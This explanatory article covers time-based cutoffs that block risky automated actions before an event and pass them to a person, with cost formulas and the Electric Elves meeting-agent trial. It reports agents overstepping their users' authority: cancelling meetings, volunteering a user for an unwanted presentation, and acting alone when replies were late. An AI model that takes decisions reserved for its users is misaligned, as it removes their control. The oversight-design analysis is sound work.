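# Time-based cutoffs: stopping risky automated actions close to an event and passing them to a human

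## What a time-based cutoff is and when it pays

A time-based cutoff is a rule that lets an automated system act on its own until a set time before an event. After that, software blocks its riskier actions and a person decides. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software, manages the catering for a 200-person conference. A month ahead, it may change the order freely. If it drops the vegetarian meals by mistake, somebody will probably notice in the caterer's next confirmation, and a phone call will fix it. If it makes the same mistake the day before the conference, there is a fair chance that nobody will notice until lunch, so on that day it has to ask a person before changing the order.

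The agent is no worse at its job on the last day. People simply have less time to notice its errors and undo them.

Cutoffs are older than AI agents. Factories stop planning software from rearranging the next few days of production, and American states may not systematically purge their voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. Neither kind of automation needs machine learning, but the reasoning behind the cutoff is the same.

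### The parts of a cutoff

The event is the fixed moment that the cutoff protects, such as a meeting, a broadcast or a landing. The clock that measures the time left belongs outside the language model. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined when agents choose to call a tool as time passes in a conversation, and found their choices significantly misaligned with people's sense of time. A few lines of ordinary code that read a calendar avoid this problem.

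Enforcement should also happen outside the model. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a tactic they call tool fencing, in which the tool itself checks each request and rejects those outside its limits. A catering tool with a cutoff would compare the current time with the conference date and refuse the change if it is too late.

The next part is the list of risky actions, those whose errors would do serious harm if nobody fixed them before the event. The list includes changing the number of meals but not drafting an email to the caterer. Safin and Balta rank what agents can do on a five-level scale, where level 4 covers changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and level 5 covers changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, but with a cutoff it also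 depends on the date. An amended catering order is at level 4 a month before the event and at level 5 on the last evening.

The cutoff is the time before the event when the agent must stop taking listed actions alone. The frozen period runs from the cutoff to the end of the protection, which is usually the event itself. An agent may start a change before the cutoff and finish it afterwards, so designers have to choose which moment counts. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied the same gap in approvals, which agents often read at one moment and act on later, and proposed checking authority when the change takes effect. For a cutoff on catering orders, that means checking the clock when the order reaches the caterer.

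Escalation passes a blocked action to a named person or team. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as an interruption that sends the decision to a higher authority and suspends the agent until an answer arrives. The time the person takes to decide is the response time. The conference will start whether or not anyone has answered, so a cutoff also needs a default for when nobody answers in time. For catering, the obvious default is to leave the order alone.

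The last part is the override, a recorded permission to carry out a blocked action during the frozen period. It should be narrow. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 published flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent did, and in the other five it stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. An override for ten extra vegetarian meals shouldn't allow a new menu, and it should lapse if the headcount changes again.

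### Similar rules

A standing approval rule is the same at all times. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version, in which the system sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then refuses some outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. People who see too many requests can develop "approval fatigue" and click yes by reflex. A cutoff reserves these requests for the days when a person's decision matters most.

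A confidence threshold stops the agent when it is unsure, whatever the date. Safin and Balta use the word "escalation" only for this kind of pause, and give the example of a public office whose system sorts incoming documents. At first, the plan was for an expert to confirm every dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped that step and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. A time-based cutoff applies even when the agent is certain, so it gives some protection when the agent is certain but wrong.

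A time-based cutoff takes effect on schedule without anyone watching, and it stops only the actions on its list. An emergency stop usually halts everything, and it depends on somebody seeing trouble and pressing the button.

A time-based cutoff looks most like an expiring permission, but it counts backwards from the event, so it doesn't matter when the agent got its permission. Computer systems commonly issue access tokens that expire a fixed time after issue. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a token can still be valid after the task is over, or can expire halfway through it. A cutoff is also a crude way to fill a gap in the research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found many ways to grant and check a permission but almost none to withdraw one as circumstances change.

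### The break-even calculation

Asking a person costs something every time, and a mistake costs something only occasionally. Whether a cutoff pays, and how early it should fall, depends on five quantities:

- p is the agent's error rate on the listed action.
- c is the cost of an error that somebody repairs before the event.
- C is the cost of an error that nobody repairs before the event.
- h is the cost of human review, including the time that automation would have saved.
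- P(t) is the chance that repair takes longer than t, the time left before the event.

Repair time runs from an error to its correction, including the time people take to notice the error. In many settings, noticing it will take the longest.

Counting only the reviewer's minutes can easily make h too low. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workflows in which people check AI drafts, also includes congestion, because each extra minute spent on one draft makes everything else in the reviewer's queue wait longer. That queue may be long the day before a conference.

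If the agent acts alone, it errs with probability p. Every error costs at least c, and with probability P(t) it costs a further C − c because the repair comes too late. The average cost of acting alone is therefore p[c + P(t)(C − c)]. Asking costs h. The cutoff should fall where the first begins to exceed the second:

p[c + P(t)(C − c)] > h

or, solved for the chance of a late repair,

P(t) > (h/p − c) / (C − c).

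Suppose the agent gets 2% of catering changes wrong. A repaired error costs $50, an unrepaired one costs $5,000, and a review costs $10. If P(t) is the chance that a mistake would still be there when the guests sit down, letting the agent act alone costs an average of 0.02 × [$50 + $4,950 × P(t)] per change, which is $1 + $99 × P(t). That exceeds the $10 review cost once P(t) is above 1/11, so with these figures a person should decide when the chance is more than about 9%.

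Converting the 9% into hours requires some knowledge of how long repairs take. For convenience, we can assume that repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which an unrepaired error has the same chance of being fixed in the next hour however long it has existed. With a mean of 10 hours, the chance that an error is still unrepaired after t hours is e^(−t/10). Setting that equal to 1/11 gives t = 10 ln 11, or about 24 hours, so the cutoff falls a day before the event.

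| Time left | Chance that repair comes too late | Average cost of acting alone | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | almost 0 | $1.00 | $10 |
| 48 hours | 0.8% | $1.81 | $10 |
| 24 hours | 9.1% | $9.98 | $10 |
| 12 hours | 30% | $30.82 | $10 |
| 1 hour | 90% | $90.58 | $10 |

The agent's error rate and the cost of an unrepaired error affect the cutoff through a logarithm, so changing them moves it less than one might expect. Halving the error rate to 1% shortens the cutoff from 24 hours to about 16.5, and doubling the cost of an unrepaired error from $5,000 to $10,000 lengthens it to about 31. The cutoff is proportional to mean repair time, so halving that to 5 hours halves the cutoff to 12. On these numbers, an organiser who wants to give the agent more freedom does better by noticing mistakes twice as fast, perhaps with an automatic summary of every changed order, than by switching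 to an agent that makes half as many.

A cutoff is useful only within a certain range of error rates. With the other figures unchanged, an agent that errs less than 0.2% of the time should act alone right up to the event, because even unrepaired $5,000 errors are too rare to justify a $10 review of each action. An agent that errs more than 20% of the time should always ask, because its errors would cost more than the reviews even if all of them were repaired.

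The exponential assumption may not hold. Twenty-four hours before a Monday morning conference is Sunday morning, when perhaps nobody is reading confirmations, so the clock may have to count only working hours. A worse problem is that some errors would never be spotted in advance, such as a wrong allergy note that looks plausible. If more than one error in eleven is of this kind, P(t) stays above 1/11 however early the agent acts. By this calculation, a standing approval rule is then better than a cutoff, which would give false reassurance.

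A closely related formula leaves out time. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of human labour to the cost of an error. In the catering example, the average cost of an error rises as the conference approaches, so the required confidence rises too, from 80% a month ahead to 99.8% at the last moment. At the 24-hour mark it passes 98%, the agent's actual accuracy. When the same accuracy figure applies to every action, a rising confidence threshold reduces to a time-based cutoff.

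The agent's own estimate is a poor source for this figure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models, all now at least a generation old, situations drawn from records of human decisions, such as whether a loan application was approved. Each model made a prediction and then chose between acting on it and escalating. Some models tended to act at a stated accuracy of little more than 50%, while others still tended to escalate above 90%. Neither size nor design explained the difference. The researchers also worked out each model's estimate of its own accuracy, which was too high in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

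They then trained one of the models to write out the cost comparison before deciding. It chose correctly in essentially every test when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was. Without that information, its score fell to about 84% because it made up its own accuracy figures. So a model can learn the arithmetic, but somebody has to supply p, preferably from a log of past actions and corrections.

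### Two assumptions about the person

The basic calculation assumes that the person always answers and never makes a mistake. In practice, people sometimes miss messages, which is why the default matters, and sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

To include the second failure, suppose reviewers miss a share e of the agent's mistakes. Review then prevents only 1 − e of them, so asking is worthwhile when (1 − e) × p[c + P(t)(C − c)] exceeds h, ignoring the time the review itself takes. If reviewers miss half the mistakes, the cutoff shrinks to about 16.5 hours, just as it would if the agent made half as many. This is slightly perverse, because the frozen period gets shorter as asking becomes less useful, even though the conference is in more danger than before.

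The value of e is not constant either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations pile up, so a more cautious system wears out the person it relies on. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), review quality can also suffer when requests come too often or under time pressure. Requests in a frozen period come under time pressure almost by definition. An organiser who extends the cutoff from one day to a week to be safe may get a week of approvals from a tired reviewer.

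*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists other ways a human check can be ineffective. The person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. It also warns that nearly all its evidence about human oversight predates agents that work alone for long stretches, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the older findings apply to them. Any value of e for an agent's reviewer is therefore a guess until somebody measures it.

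### Where the idea comes from

Half of the idea comes from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote about remotely operated underwater vehicles, whose operators and computers had to divide the work. They proposed a scale of levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control, at a time when people tended to think of a system as either automated or not.

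Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed the scale in 2000. In their ten-step version, the computer at step 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead, and at step 7 it acts and then reports what it did. The catering agent works at step 7 until the cutoff and at step 5 from then on. If it went ahead after the cutoff when nobody answered, it would be at something like step 6. They also let the level of automation differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A cutoff needs to restrict only carrying out actions, so the agent can keep tracking the headcount and drafting changes through the last night.

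The scale describes the possible arrangements but gives no rule for choosing one. Sheridan and Parasuraman came closer to a rule in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which compares the expected value of giving a failure-detection task to a person or to a machine. The comparison uses the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, the prior probability of a failure, and the benefit or loss from each possible outcome.

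The other half comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a choice should change when nobody can take it back. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, summarizes their argument. A decision-maker can clear a forest now for an immediate gain B. With probability q, they will later learn that the forest was worth more standing, and that clearing it caused a loss L. If they could undo the clearing, they should clear whenever B is positive and reverse it if they learn the forest was worth more. If they can't, they should clear only when B exceeds qL/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate. This higher threshold reflects the value of keeping the option open. That value depends only on irreversibility and the prospect of learning more, so it exists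 even for a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses illustrative numbers to show the value of waiting before deciding whether to preserve or develop a forest. If the forest proves valuable after the wait, preserving it yields 320 and developing it yields 140. If it proves ordinary, preserving it yields only 60 and developing it still yields 140. Someone who waits can choose the better option in each case, which at even odds is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing in advance to preserve the forest.

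In the catering example, p × P(t)(C − c) plays the same role as Arrow and Fisher's hurdle. It is close to zero while repair is likely and grows as the conference nears, which fits the OECD's remark that irreversibility comes in many gradations. Information about the forest arrives with time, but someone has to check the catering order to learn anything about it, which costs h. The OECD chapter says that delay gains nothing when nothing can be learned. A reviewer who knows no more than the agent, and has no way to find out, adds $10 to the bill without improving the decision.

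Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming build up. The agent's blocked request may have been correct. If forty more people really have registered, leaving the order unchanged will be as hard to fix by lunchtime as changing it wrongly.

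## Office agents that rescheduled meetings: the Electric Elves trial of 2000

Leaving things alone when nobody answers is only one possible default, and sometimes a bad one. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute found this in 2000, when they gave software agents some control over their own meetings. At first, the agents waited for answers that never came. After a fix, they stopped waiting too soon and cancelled meetings that should have gone ahead.

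The researchers called the system Electric Elves. The fullest account of it is *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, three of the people who built and used it. Adjustable autonomy is the study of systems that vary how much they decide on their own.

### What the agents could do

Ten people in one research group used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. Each had an agent called Friday, which ran day and night. Friday tracked its user through their calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII handheld computer. To ask a question, it opened a box on the user's office screen or sent a message to the handheld or a mobile phone. The first version learned rules from examples, and its replacement calculated what to do, mostly from costs and probabilities that the researchers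 had set; neither used a language model.

Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would make a meeting on time. If not, it could delay the meeting, cancel it, or tell the others to start without the user. It could also volunteer its user to give a research presentation, and it ordered lunch. The risky actions here are cancelling meetings, making wrong announcements and volunteering the user. The event is the meeting, which is unusual because the agent could move it.

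The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes on their own. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002), which describes the wider system, gives different totals of 1,128 meetings monitored and 285 rescheduled, 230 of them automatically. By either count, the agents acted alone often enough for people to notice bad decisions.

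### Two defaults that failed

The first version of Friday copied an earlier scheduling assistant called CAP. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, then asked its user what to do and whether they would want it to make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning algorithm, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees (branching sets of rules). One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday could take it without asking.

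Early tests went well, but problems arose when the rules required Friday to ask the user and the user was away from the screen. Friday then waited indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting to hear whether to begin, and sometimes they never heard.

So the researchers added a time limit. If the user had not answered within five minutes, Friday took whatever action its rules suggested. This was an improvement, but Scerri and colleagues report four dramatic failures once the agents were in round-the-clock use:

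- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had drawn too general a rule from its examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something.
- One agent delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
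- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had asked him first, got no answer in time, and fell back on a rule learned from too few examples.

A better default would not have prevented all of these failures. The one involving the director's meeting came from a bad rule, and the 50 delays came from a rule that ignored the disruption of each delay. The time limit directly caused the other two. Friday asked only when it had learned that its user wanted to make that sort of decision, so whenever the limit expired, it made a decision it was supposed to leave to the user. The limit was also the same for trivial and serious decisions, and it ran from the moment Friday asked, so it could expire well before the meeting.

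### Asking, delaying and acting in sequence

The replacement used what Scerri and colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. They write each strategy as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A lets the agent decide, and D changes the arrangements, which here usually meant delaying the meeting. The original Friday followed H. After the repair it followed H(5)A, which meant that it asked, waited five minutes and then acted. The replacement could follow longer strategies such as HDHA, in which the agent asks, delays the meeting if there is no answer, asks again, and then decides for itself.

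Chalupsky and colleagues describe one plan that the new system produced. If the user isn't at the meeting five minutes before the start, Friday asks what to do. At the start time it keeps waiting. If the user still hasn't appeared five minutes after the start, Friday delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

In these strategies, the human has the first chance to decide, and the agent gets the decision as time runs out. A cutoff instead passes authority from the agent to the human as the event approaches. Once the agent has escalated an action, though, it has the same problem of what to do if the person doesn't respond.

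Many earlier systems made no provision for a late or missing reply because their designers assumed users would answer promptly. LookOut, a calendar assistant that Eric Horvitz described in 1999, chose between acting, asking the user and doing nothing, but did not account for the user failing to answer.

To compare strategies, the researchers calculated the expected utility of each one, meaning its average value over everything that might happen. The calculation needs three main quantities:

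- Qₕ(t) and Qₐ(t) are the average values of a decision made at time t by the human and by the agent, allowing for mistakes and what they cost.
- f(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at time t.
- W(t) is the cost of having waited until t, such as the time of colleagues sitting in a meeting room.

For the strategy of asking and then waiting indefinitely, the expected utility is

∫ f(t) [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

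For every moment at which an answer might arrive, the formula takes the value of the person's decision, subtracts the cost of the wait, and weights the result by the chance of an answer at that moment. If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the integral stops at T and a second term covers the cases with no answer:

∫ f(t) [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt, from t = 0 to T, plus (chance of no answer by T) × [Qₐ(T) − W(T)].

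Qₕ − Qₐ is the value of a person's answer, which the break-even formula for cutoffs estimates from error rates and costs. That formula treats the cost of asking as fixed, but in Electric Elves it grows until the person replies.

Users answered a box on the office screen in five minutes on average and a message on the handheld in an hour, but they took about two days to say whether they wanted to give a presentation. The researchers assumed that a user's judgement was worth about as much as Friday's in some cases and ten times as much in others, typically when the meeting was important. These assumptions explain why the five-minute limit, H(5)A, does well when the agent decides about as well as its user and very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much.

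### When the agent should stop waiting

Lemma 1 in the same paper gives the condition for adding a final A to a strategy. The agent should eventually take the decision back if, at some time t before the deadline,

∫ f(s) W(s) ds − W(t) > Qₕ(t) − Qₐ(t),

where the integral runs from t to the deadline, the point at which waiting costs stop growing. The left side is the expected cost of continuing to wait for the person. The right side is how much better the person's decision would be than the agent's.

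Suppose, for illustration, that the user's decision is worth $60 more than Friday's. The user takes five minutes to answer on average, and is equally likely to answer in any minute, however long the question has been open. Waiting another minute then gives roughly a one-in-five chance of an answer, and that chance is worth about $12.

If idle colleagues cost a steady $3 a minute, Friday should wait indefinitely, because each additional minute of waiting is worth $12. If the cost starts at $3 a minute and doubles every five minutes, it reaches $12 after ten minutes, and Friday should then decide for itself. If the user has only the handheld, with an average response time of an hour, a minute's wait is worth about $1, so Friday should act immediately without asking.

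Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude that when waiting costs don't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the person indefinitely, even if the total cost could become large. Freezing and waiting therefore isn't always a mistake. They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and calculated the best strategy for each. When waiting costs rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the best-qualified decision-maker and leave it there. When costs rose quickly, it was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then take the decision back. Longer sequences of handoffs were most useful when costs rose at rates between these extremes. Across all the groups, the best strategy passed the decision on more than once in about 70% of cases.

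In the researchers' model, the harm from waiting rises quickly for meetings. The researchers calculated expected utilities for six common situations, in arbitrary units where higher is better. The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large meetings.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, then act (HA) | Ask, delay, then act (HDA) |
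|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

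Asking and then acting beats acting at once in five of the six situations. The two are equal for a large meeting when the user is away, because a useful answer is very unlikely. Asking and waiting is the worst choice in every row.

The enormous negative numbers, on the order of 10¹⁷, shouldn't be taken literally. The researchers assumed that waiting costs rise exponentially, partly because a long delay is much worse than a short one and partly to simplify the mathematics. As a result, a few late replies dominate the average. With steadier costs, asking and waiting could have been the better choice, by Lemma 1. But the problem was real, since people had been left sitting in meeting rooms on the first Friday.

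Most good strategies ended with the agent deciding because its decision, although usually worse than the user's, was available immediately and limited the loss. This counts against a cutoff that freezes everything until somebody answers, since such a rule assumes that doing nothing is harmless. That may be nearly true of a catering order that was correct yesterday, but if a participant is missing, doing nothing keeps everyone else waiting. Whoever designs a cutoff has to weigh the harm of inaction as well as the harm of the actions the cutoff blocks.

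### Choosing a strategy for each situation

No single strategy suited every meeting, so Friday had to choose between them. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard method of planning when outcomes are uncertain, which starts from a list of possible situations called states. Each of Friday's states included the user's location, the time relative to the meeting, and whether the user had answered. Each meeting had about 2,800 states, mainly because the researchers divided time very finely.

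For each state, the planner had a probability and a score for each possible next outcome. Keeping colleagues waiting, changing the schedule and interrupting the user all lowered the score, and a message to a phone lowered it more than a box on the office screen. The planner worked out the best action in every state, taking into account the decisions that might follow. If the user left the office halfway through, Friday switched to the action for the new location.

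The planner was sometimes unnecessary. Friday agents also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and an auctioneer agent had to decide when to stop waiting for bids or for the team leader's choice. Because the stakes and the pattern of bids varied little between auctions, the researchers tried replacing the planner with three lines of code that followed one fixed strategy, ask and then act. In the logs of three past auctions, the planner had closed the bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining, and the simpler code would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining. Scerri and colleagues put the differences at no more than a few hours. Three auctions are a small sample, but they suggest that a fixed rule can do nearly as well as a planner when events are much alike.

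### Delaying the meeting to buy time

When neither waiting for an answer nor acting on its own was attractive, Friday could delay the meeting. In the researchers' model, a 15-minute delay reduces the harm of waiting at the original start time to what it was 15 minutes earlier. The delay also disrupts everybody's day, by an amount that depends on the meeting. Moving an informal chat is much less disruptive than moving a full lecture at 5 p.m. on a Friday.

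A delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected harm from waiting than it causes through disruption. The benefit is greatest when the person is moderately likely to respond, because somebody who is about to answer anyway doesn't need the extra time and somebody who is out of reach won't use it.

In the table, adding a delay between asking and acting helps in only one row, by 0.15, and makes things clearly worse when the user is away from the department. In four of the six situations, however, the actual planner delayed twice before asking anything. The simple calculation assumes that users stay where they are, whereas the planner allowed for the chance that they would move, so it could gain information by delaying.

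To prevent another meeting from being delayed 50 times, the researchers made the penalty for a delay depend on how many times the meeting had already been moved. A fourth delay carried an infinite penalty, which in effect prohibited it. Because the planner accounted for possible later delays, it also favored one long delay over several short ones.

Few other events are this flexible. A general election, for example, can't be delayed by 15 minutes so that someone can answer a message. Even in Electric Elves, the harm from postponing the research meeting outweighed the benefit of having more time to choose a speaker.

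### Limits set by the users

Some users wanted more certainty than a calculation based on averages could give. They might know, for example, that they always dealt with meetings themselves when in the office, but few people could express that as a probability distribution. Scerri and colleagues therefore built a tool that let users forbid or require particular actions and states.

One example in the tool is very close to a time-based cutoff. It required Friday to ask before acting five minutes before a meeting if the other participants had already received information about the user's attendance. Some users also forbade their agents to move meetings into the lunch hour. The tool accepted comparisons such as "greater than", so a rule could cover a whole span of time, which amounts to a frozen period.

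The planner had to obey these rules without exception. It normally gives each state a single score, the expected utility, but the researchers replaced this with three entries: whether a forbidden action or state could follow, which required actions or states were sure to follow, and the expected utility. The planner compared the entries in that order, using each one only to break ties in the earlier ones, so no gain in expected utility could compensate for breaking a prohibition.

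If a user's rules together ruled out every action in some state, the planner treated that state as forbidden, along with any earlier action that might lead to it. Friday therefore avoided situations where it would have no permitted action.

The planner first marks every state in which the agent would immediately break a prohibition. It then marks every state from which the next step could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until no more states qualify. No sequence of steps in the plan leads from an unmarked state to a violation, so the probability of a violation from there is zero. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes priority, and the agent can detect the conflict and tell the user.

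The guarantee depends on the planner having accurate information. If the GPS receiver reported the wrong location, Friday could look up the wrong state and break a rule without detecting it. The proof also requires that people can analyse the calculation behind Friday's decisions. Nobody can similarly prove that a language model will follow an instruction in its prompt, which is one reason to put the time check in the tool instead.

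To test how the rules affected planning, the researchers pooled all the users' rules and got ten distinct ones. They added these one at a time to a planner with 2,760 states, in five different orders, and averaged the results. With all ten in force, 1,180 states were off limits, and the average number of actions available in each remaining state fell from about 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly its square root. Planning also became faster, by 28% for the original planner and by 53% for an enlarged version with 4,400 states. The planner still had a great many strategies to choose from, and no individual user had supplied as many as ten rules. The experiment did not measure whether meetings went any better.

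A strict prohibition also has a drawback that the experiment didn't measure. If Friday must ask and may not act, it has to ask and wait for as long as the rule applies, which is the approach with the worst results in the table. This is almost no drawback for a user who is in the office and always replies, but if the same user were on a plane, the rule would recreate the original failure unless they had limited it to times when they were in the office.

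### How strong the evidence is

The new version never repeated any of the four failures. Scerri and colleagues say its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Members of the group almost stopped emailing each other about late arrivals. Some users started turning up a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page.

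The trial compared the system before and after it was changed, in one group of users with no control group. The users included the people who built the system, who understood its quirks and wanted it to succeed. The researchers acknowledge that user feedback is subjective and that it was hard to say whether any given decision was the best one. The evidence that the first version was bad is much stronger than the evidence that the second was close to ideal.

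The parameter tests involved no users. The researchers changed one penalty at a time, recalculated the plan, and counted the states in which Friday would ask, delay the meeting, or announce that its user was or wasn't coming. As the penalty for rescheduling rose, the number of states in which Friday asked first increased and then fell. Friday could act alone when the penalty was low, because a mistake did little harm, and when it was very high, because the agent could safely decide to leave the meeting where it was.

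The penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced a similar peak, but for a more worrying reason. When the penalty was very high, Friday acted alone instead of waiting for an answer, even though its judgement was poor. The agent also went fairly abruptly from asking often to not asking at all as the user's average response time lengthened. A system like this makes the most unsupervised decisions when people are slow to respond and delays are heavily penalised, which is roughly the situation just before an event.

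Small changes to the settings in daily use made little difference to the plan, so modest errors in the researchers' estimates probably did little harm. At other settings the plan could change sharply, especially when the value assigned to holding the meeting without the user changed. Another organisation would have to estimate its own values for these settings and repeat the tests.

The model treated every human answer as correct. If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, the planner treated their on-time arrival at the new start as certain, although they might still be late. In the break-even calculation, this amounts to setting the reviewer's error rate to zero. The model also covered only one decision at a time, although the researchers pointed out that a person with many questions to answer is less likely to respond promptly to any of them.

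An experiment from outside the group gives the model some support. Goodrich, Olsen, Crandall and Palmer (2001) measured how robots with four different degrees of independence performed as their operator neglected them, and found that more independent robots lost less performance. Scerri and colleagues' model reproduced the general shape of those results, although they already knew that shape when they applied the model.

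### Later tests and extensions

Two of the same researchers, Scerri and Tambe, later worked on simulated firefighting. *The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) described DEFACTO, a system in which a human incident commander worked with a team of software-controlled fire engines to save as many buildings as possible. The team could make the decisions itself, pass them all to the commander, or pass on only those it had failed to settle.

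The commander sometimes made the results worse. Adding fire engines could also worsen the results of a team that included a human, although it improved those of an all-software team in the same circumstances. These were simulations, but they undermine the assumption in Electric Elves that the person's answer is right whenever it comes. The researchers proposed letting the team choose its strategy to suit the situation and, in extreme cases, leave the human out. Passing a decision to a person at a cutoff therefore helps only if the person can decide better than the system in the time available.

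AI agents have revived interest in the approach. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using transfer-of-control strategies to govern when these agents act, ask for information, seek authorization or return control. The models would have to cover matters that hardly arose in the meeting trial, including what an agent's tools might do, whether anyone can reverse the effects, and which permissions the agent holds. It also proposes that users be able to limit an agent's choices without specifying every action, much as Electric Elves users did when they protected their lunch hours. An agent can model how its behaviour affects what people will delegate to it later, but the paper argues that gaining more autonomy is no substitute for respecting the limits a user has chosen.

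*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) drops the assumption of a single decision. In its mathematical model, several agents share one human supervisor who is only sometimes available. Each agent's task is missing a piece of information, which the agent can look for in existing records or request from the person. After asking, the agent continues with the rest of its work, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. Friday could do little for a meeting while it waited, but an agent with other work loses less by asking, so it can ask earlier. In the catering example, it could request the final headcount three days before the conference and draft the table plan in the meantime, which would give a slow reply a better chance of arriving before the cutoff. The agent can't guess in this model, so if the records don't contain the answer and the person never replies, the task remains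 unfinished, much as it did with the first version of Friday.

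## Holding back risky software changes before big events: Meta, Prime Video and Netflix

The meeting agents in Electric Elves usually had one decision at a time to pass to a person, but a large software company may have thousands of code changes waiting before a shopping holiday, too many for people to review. Companies have traditionally used a release freeze, which blocks every change until the event is over. Meta, Amazon's Prime Video and Netflix have each looked for a less drastic approach by trying to identify which changes are risky.

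### The ordinary release freeze

Online services release new code through an automated pipeline. An engineer submits a change, colleagues review it, and software tests it and installs it on the company's servers. During a freeze, the pipeline blocks the installation, and doing so needs no machine learning.

The event is a shopping holiday or a live broadcast, and the risky action is deploying new code. The freeze covers the event as well as the run-up to it, because the service has to keep working throughout. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why Meta froze its code over Black Friday. More people were using its products, so an outage would do more harm, and fewer engineers were at work to fix one. In the break-even calculation, these correspond to greater harm from an unrepaired error and a longer repair time.

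Freezes were common, at least until recently. TechHQ's *Code freezing* (2020) reports a survey of 245 professionals by Gremlin, a reliability company, in which 77% had used a freeze before a big event at least some of the time. The figure was 92% among companies more than 25 years old and about half among those less than two years old.

Code freezes date from when software shipped on tapes and discs and mistakes were very expensive to correct. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies later learned to freeze only the copy of the code about to ship, while engineers kept working in another. At Meta, all engineers change a single main copy, so a freeze there stops everyone.

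A freeze delays fixes as well as new features, and urgent updates need special handling. Engineers who know a freeze is coming hurry to finish before it, so a rule meant to prevent late errors fills the last hours before the cutoff with rushed work. Afterwards, the postponed changes all arrive together. If something then breaks, engineers have many more possible causes to check, so repairs probably take longer.

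### From frozen folders to a score for each change

At first, Meta's release engineers decided what to freeze. In the strictest periods, called red zones, the company's tools blocked every change unless its author got an exception. Engineers objected that this also stopped changes to internal tools, which could not have caused an outage for users.

Meta then tried freezing only the dangerous parts of the code. Managers in each area named an expert, who listed the folders where a mistake would do the most damage. The tools either blocked changes to those folders or asked the author for a reason and sometimes an expert's approval. Mockus and colleagues checked this method against past records and found that it would have stopped 27.3% of all changes and only about 38% of those that caused a serious incident, which is not much better than picking changes at random. The lists also needed constant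 upkeep and did not distinguish a harmless edit to a comment from a rewrite of the same file.

The next step was a risk gate, a rule that blocks only the actions scored above a risk threshold. The break-even formula from the catering example shows why this can beat a full freeze. Solved for the error rate, it says to stop an action when

p > h / [c + P(t)(C − c)],

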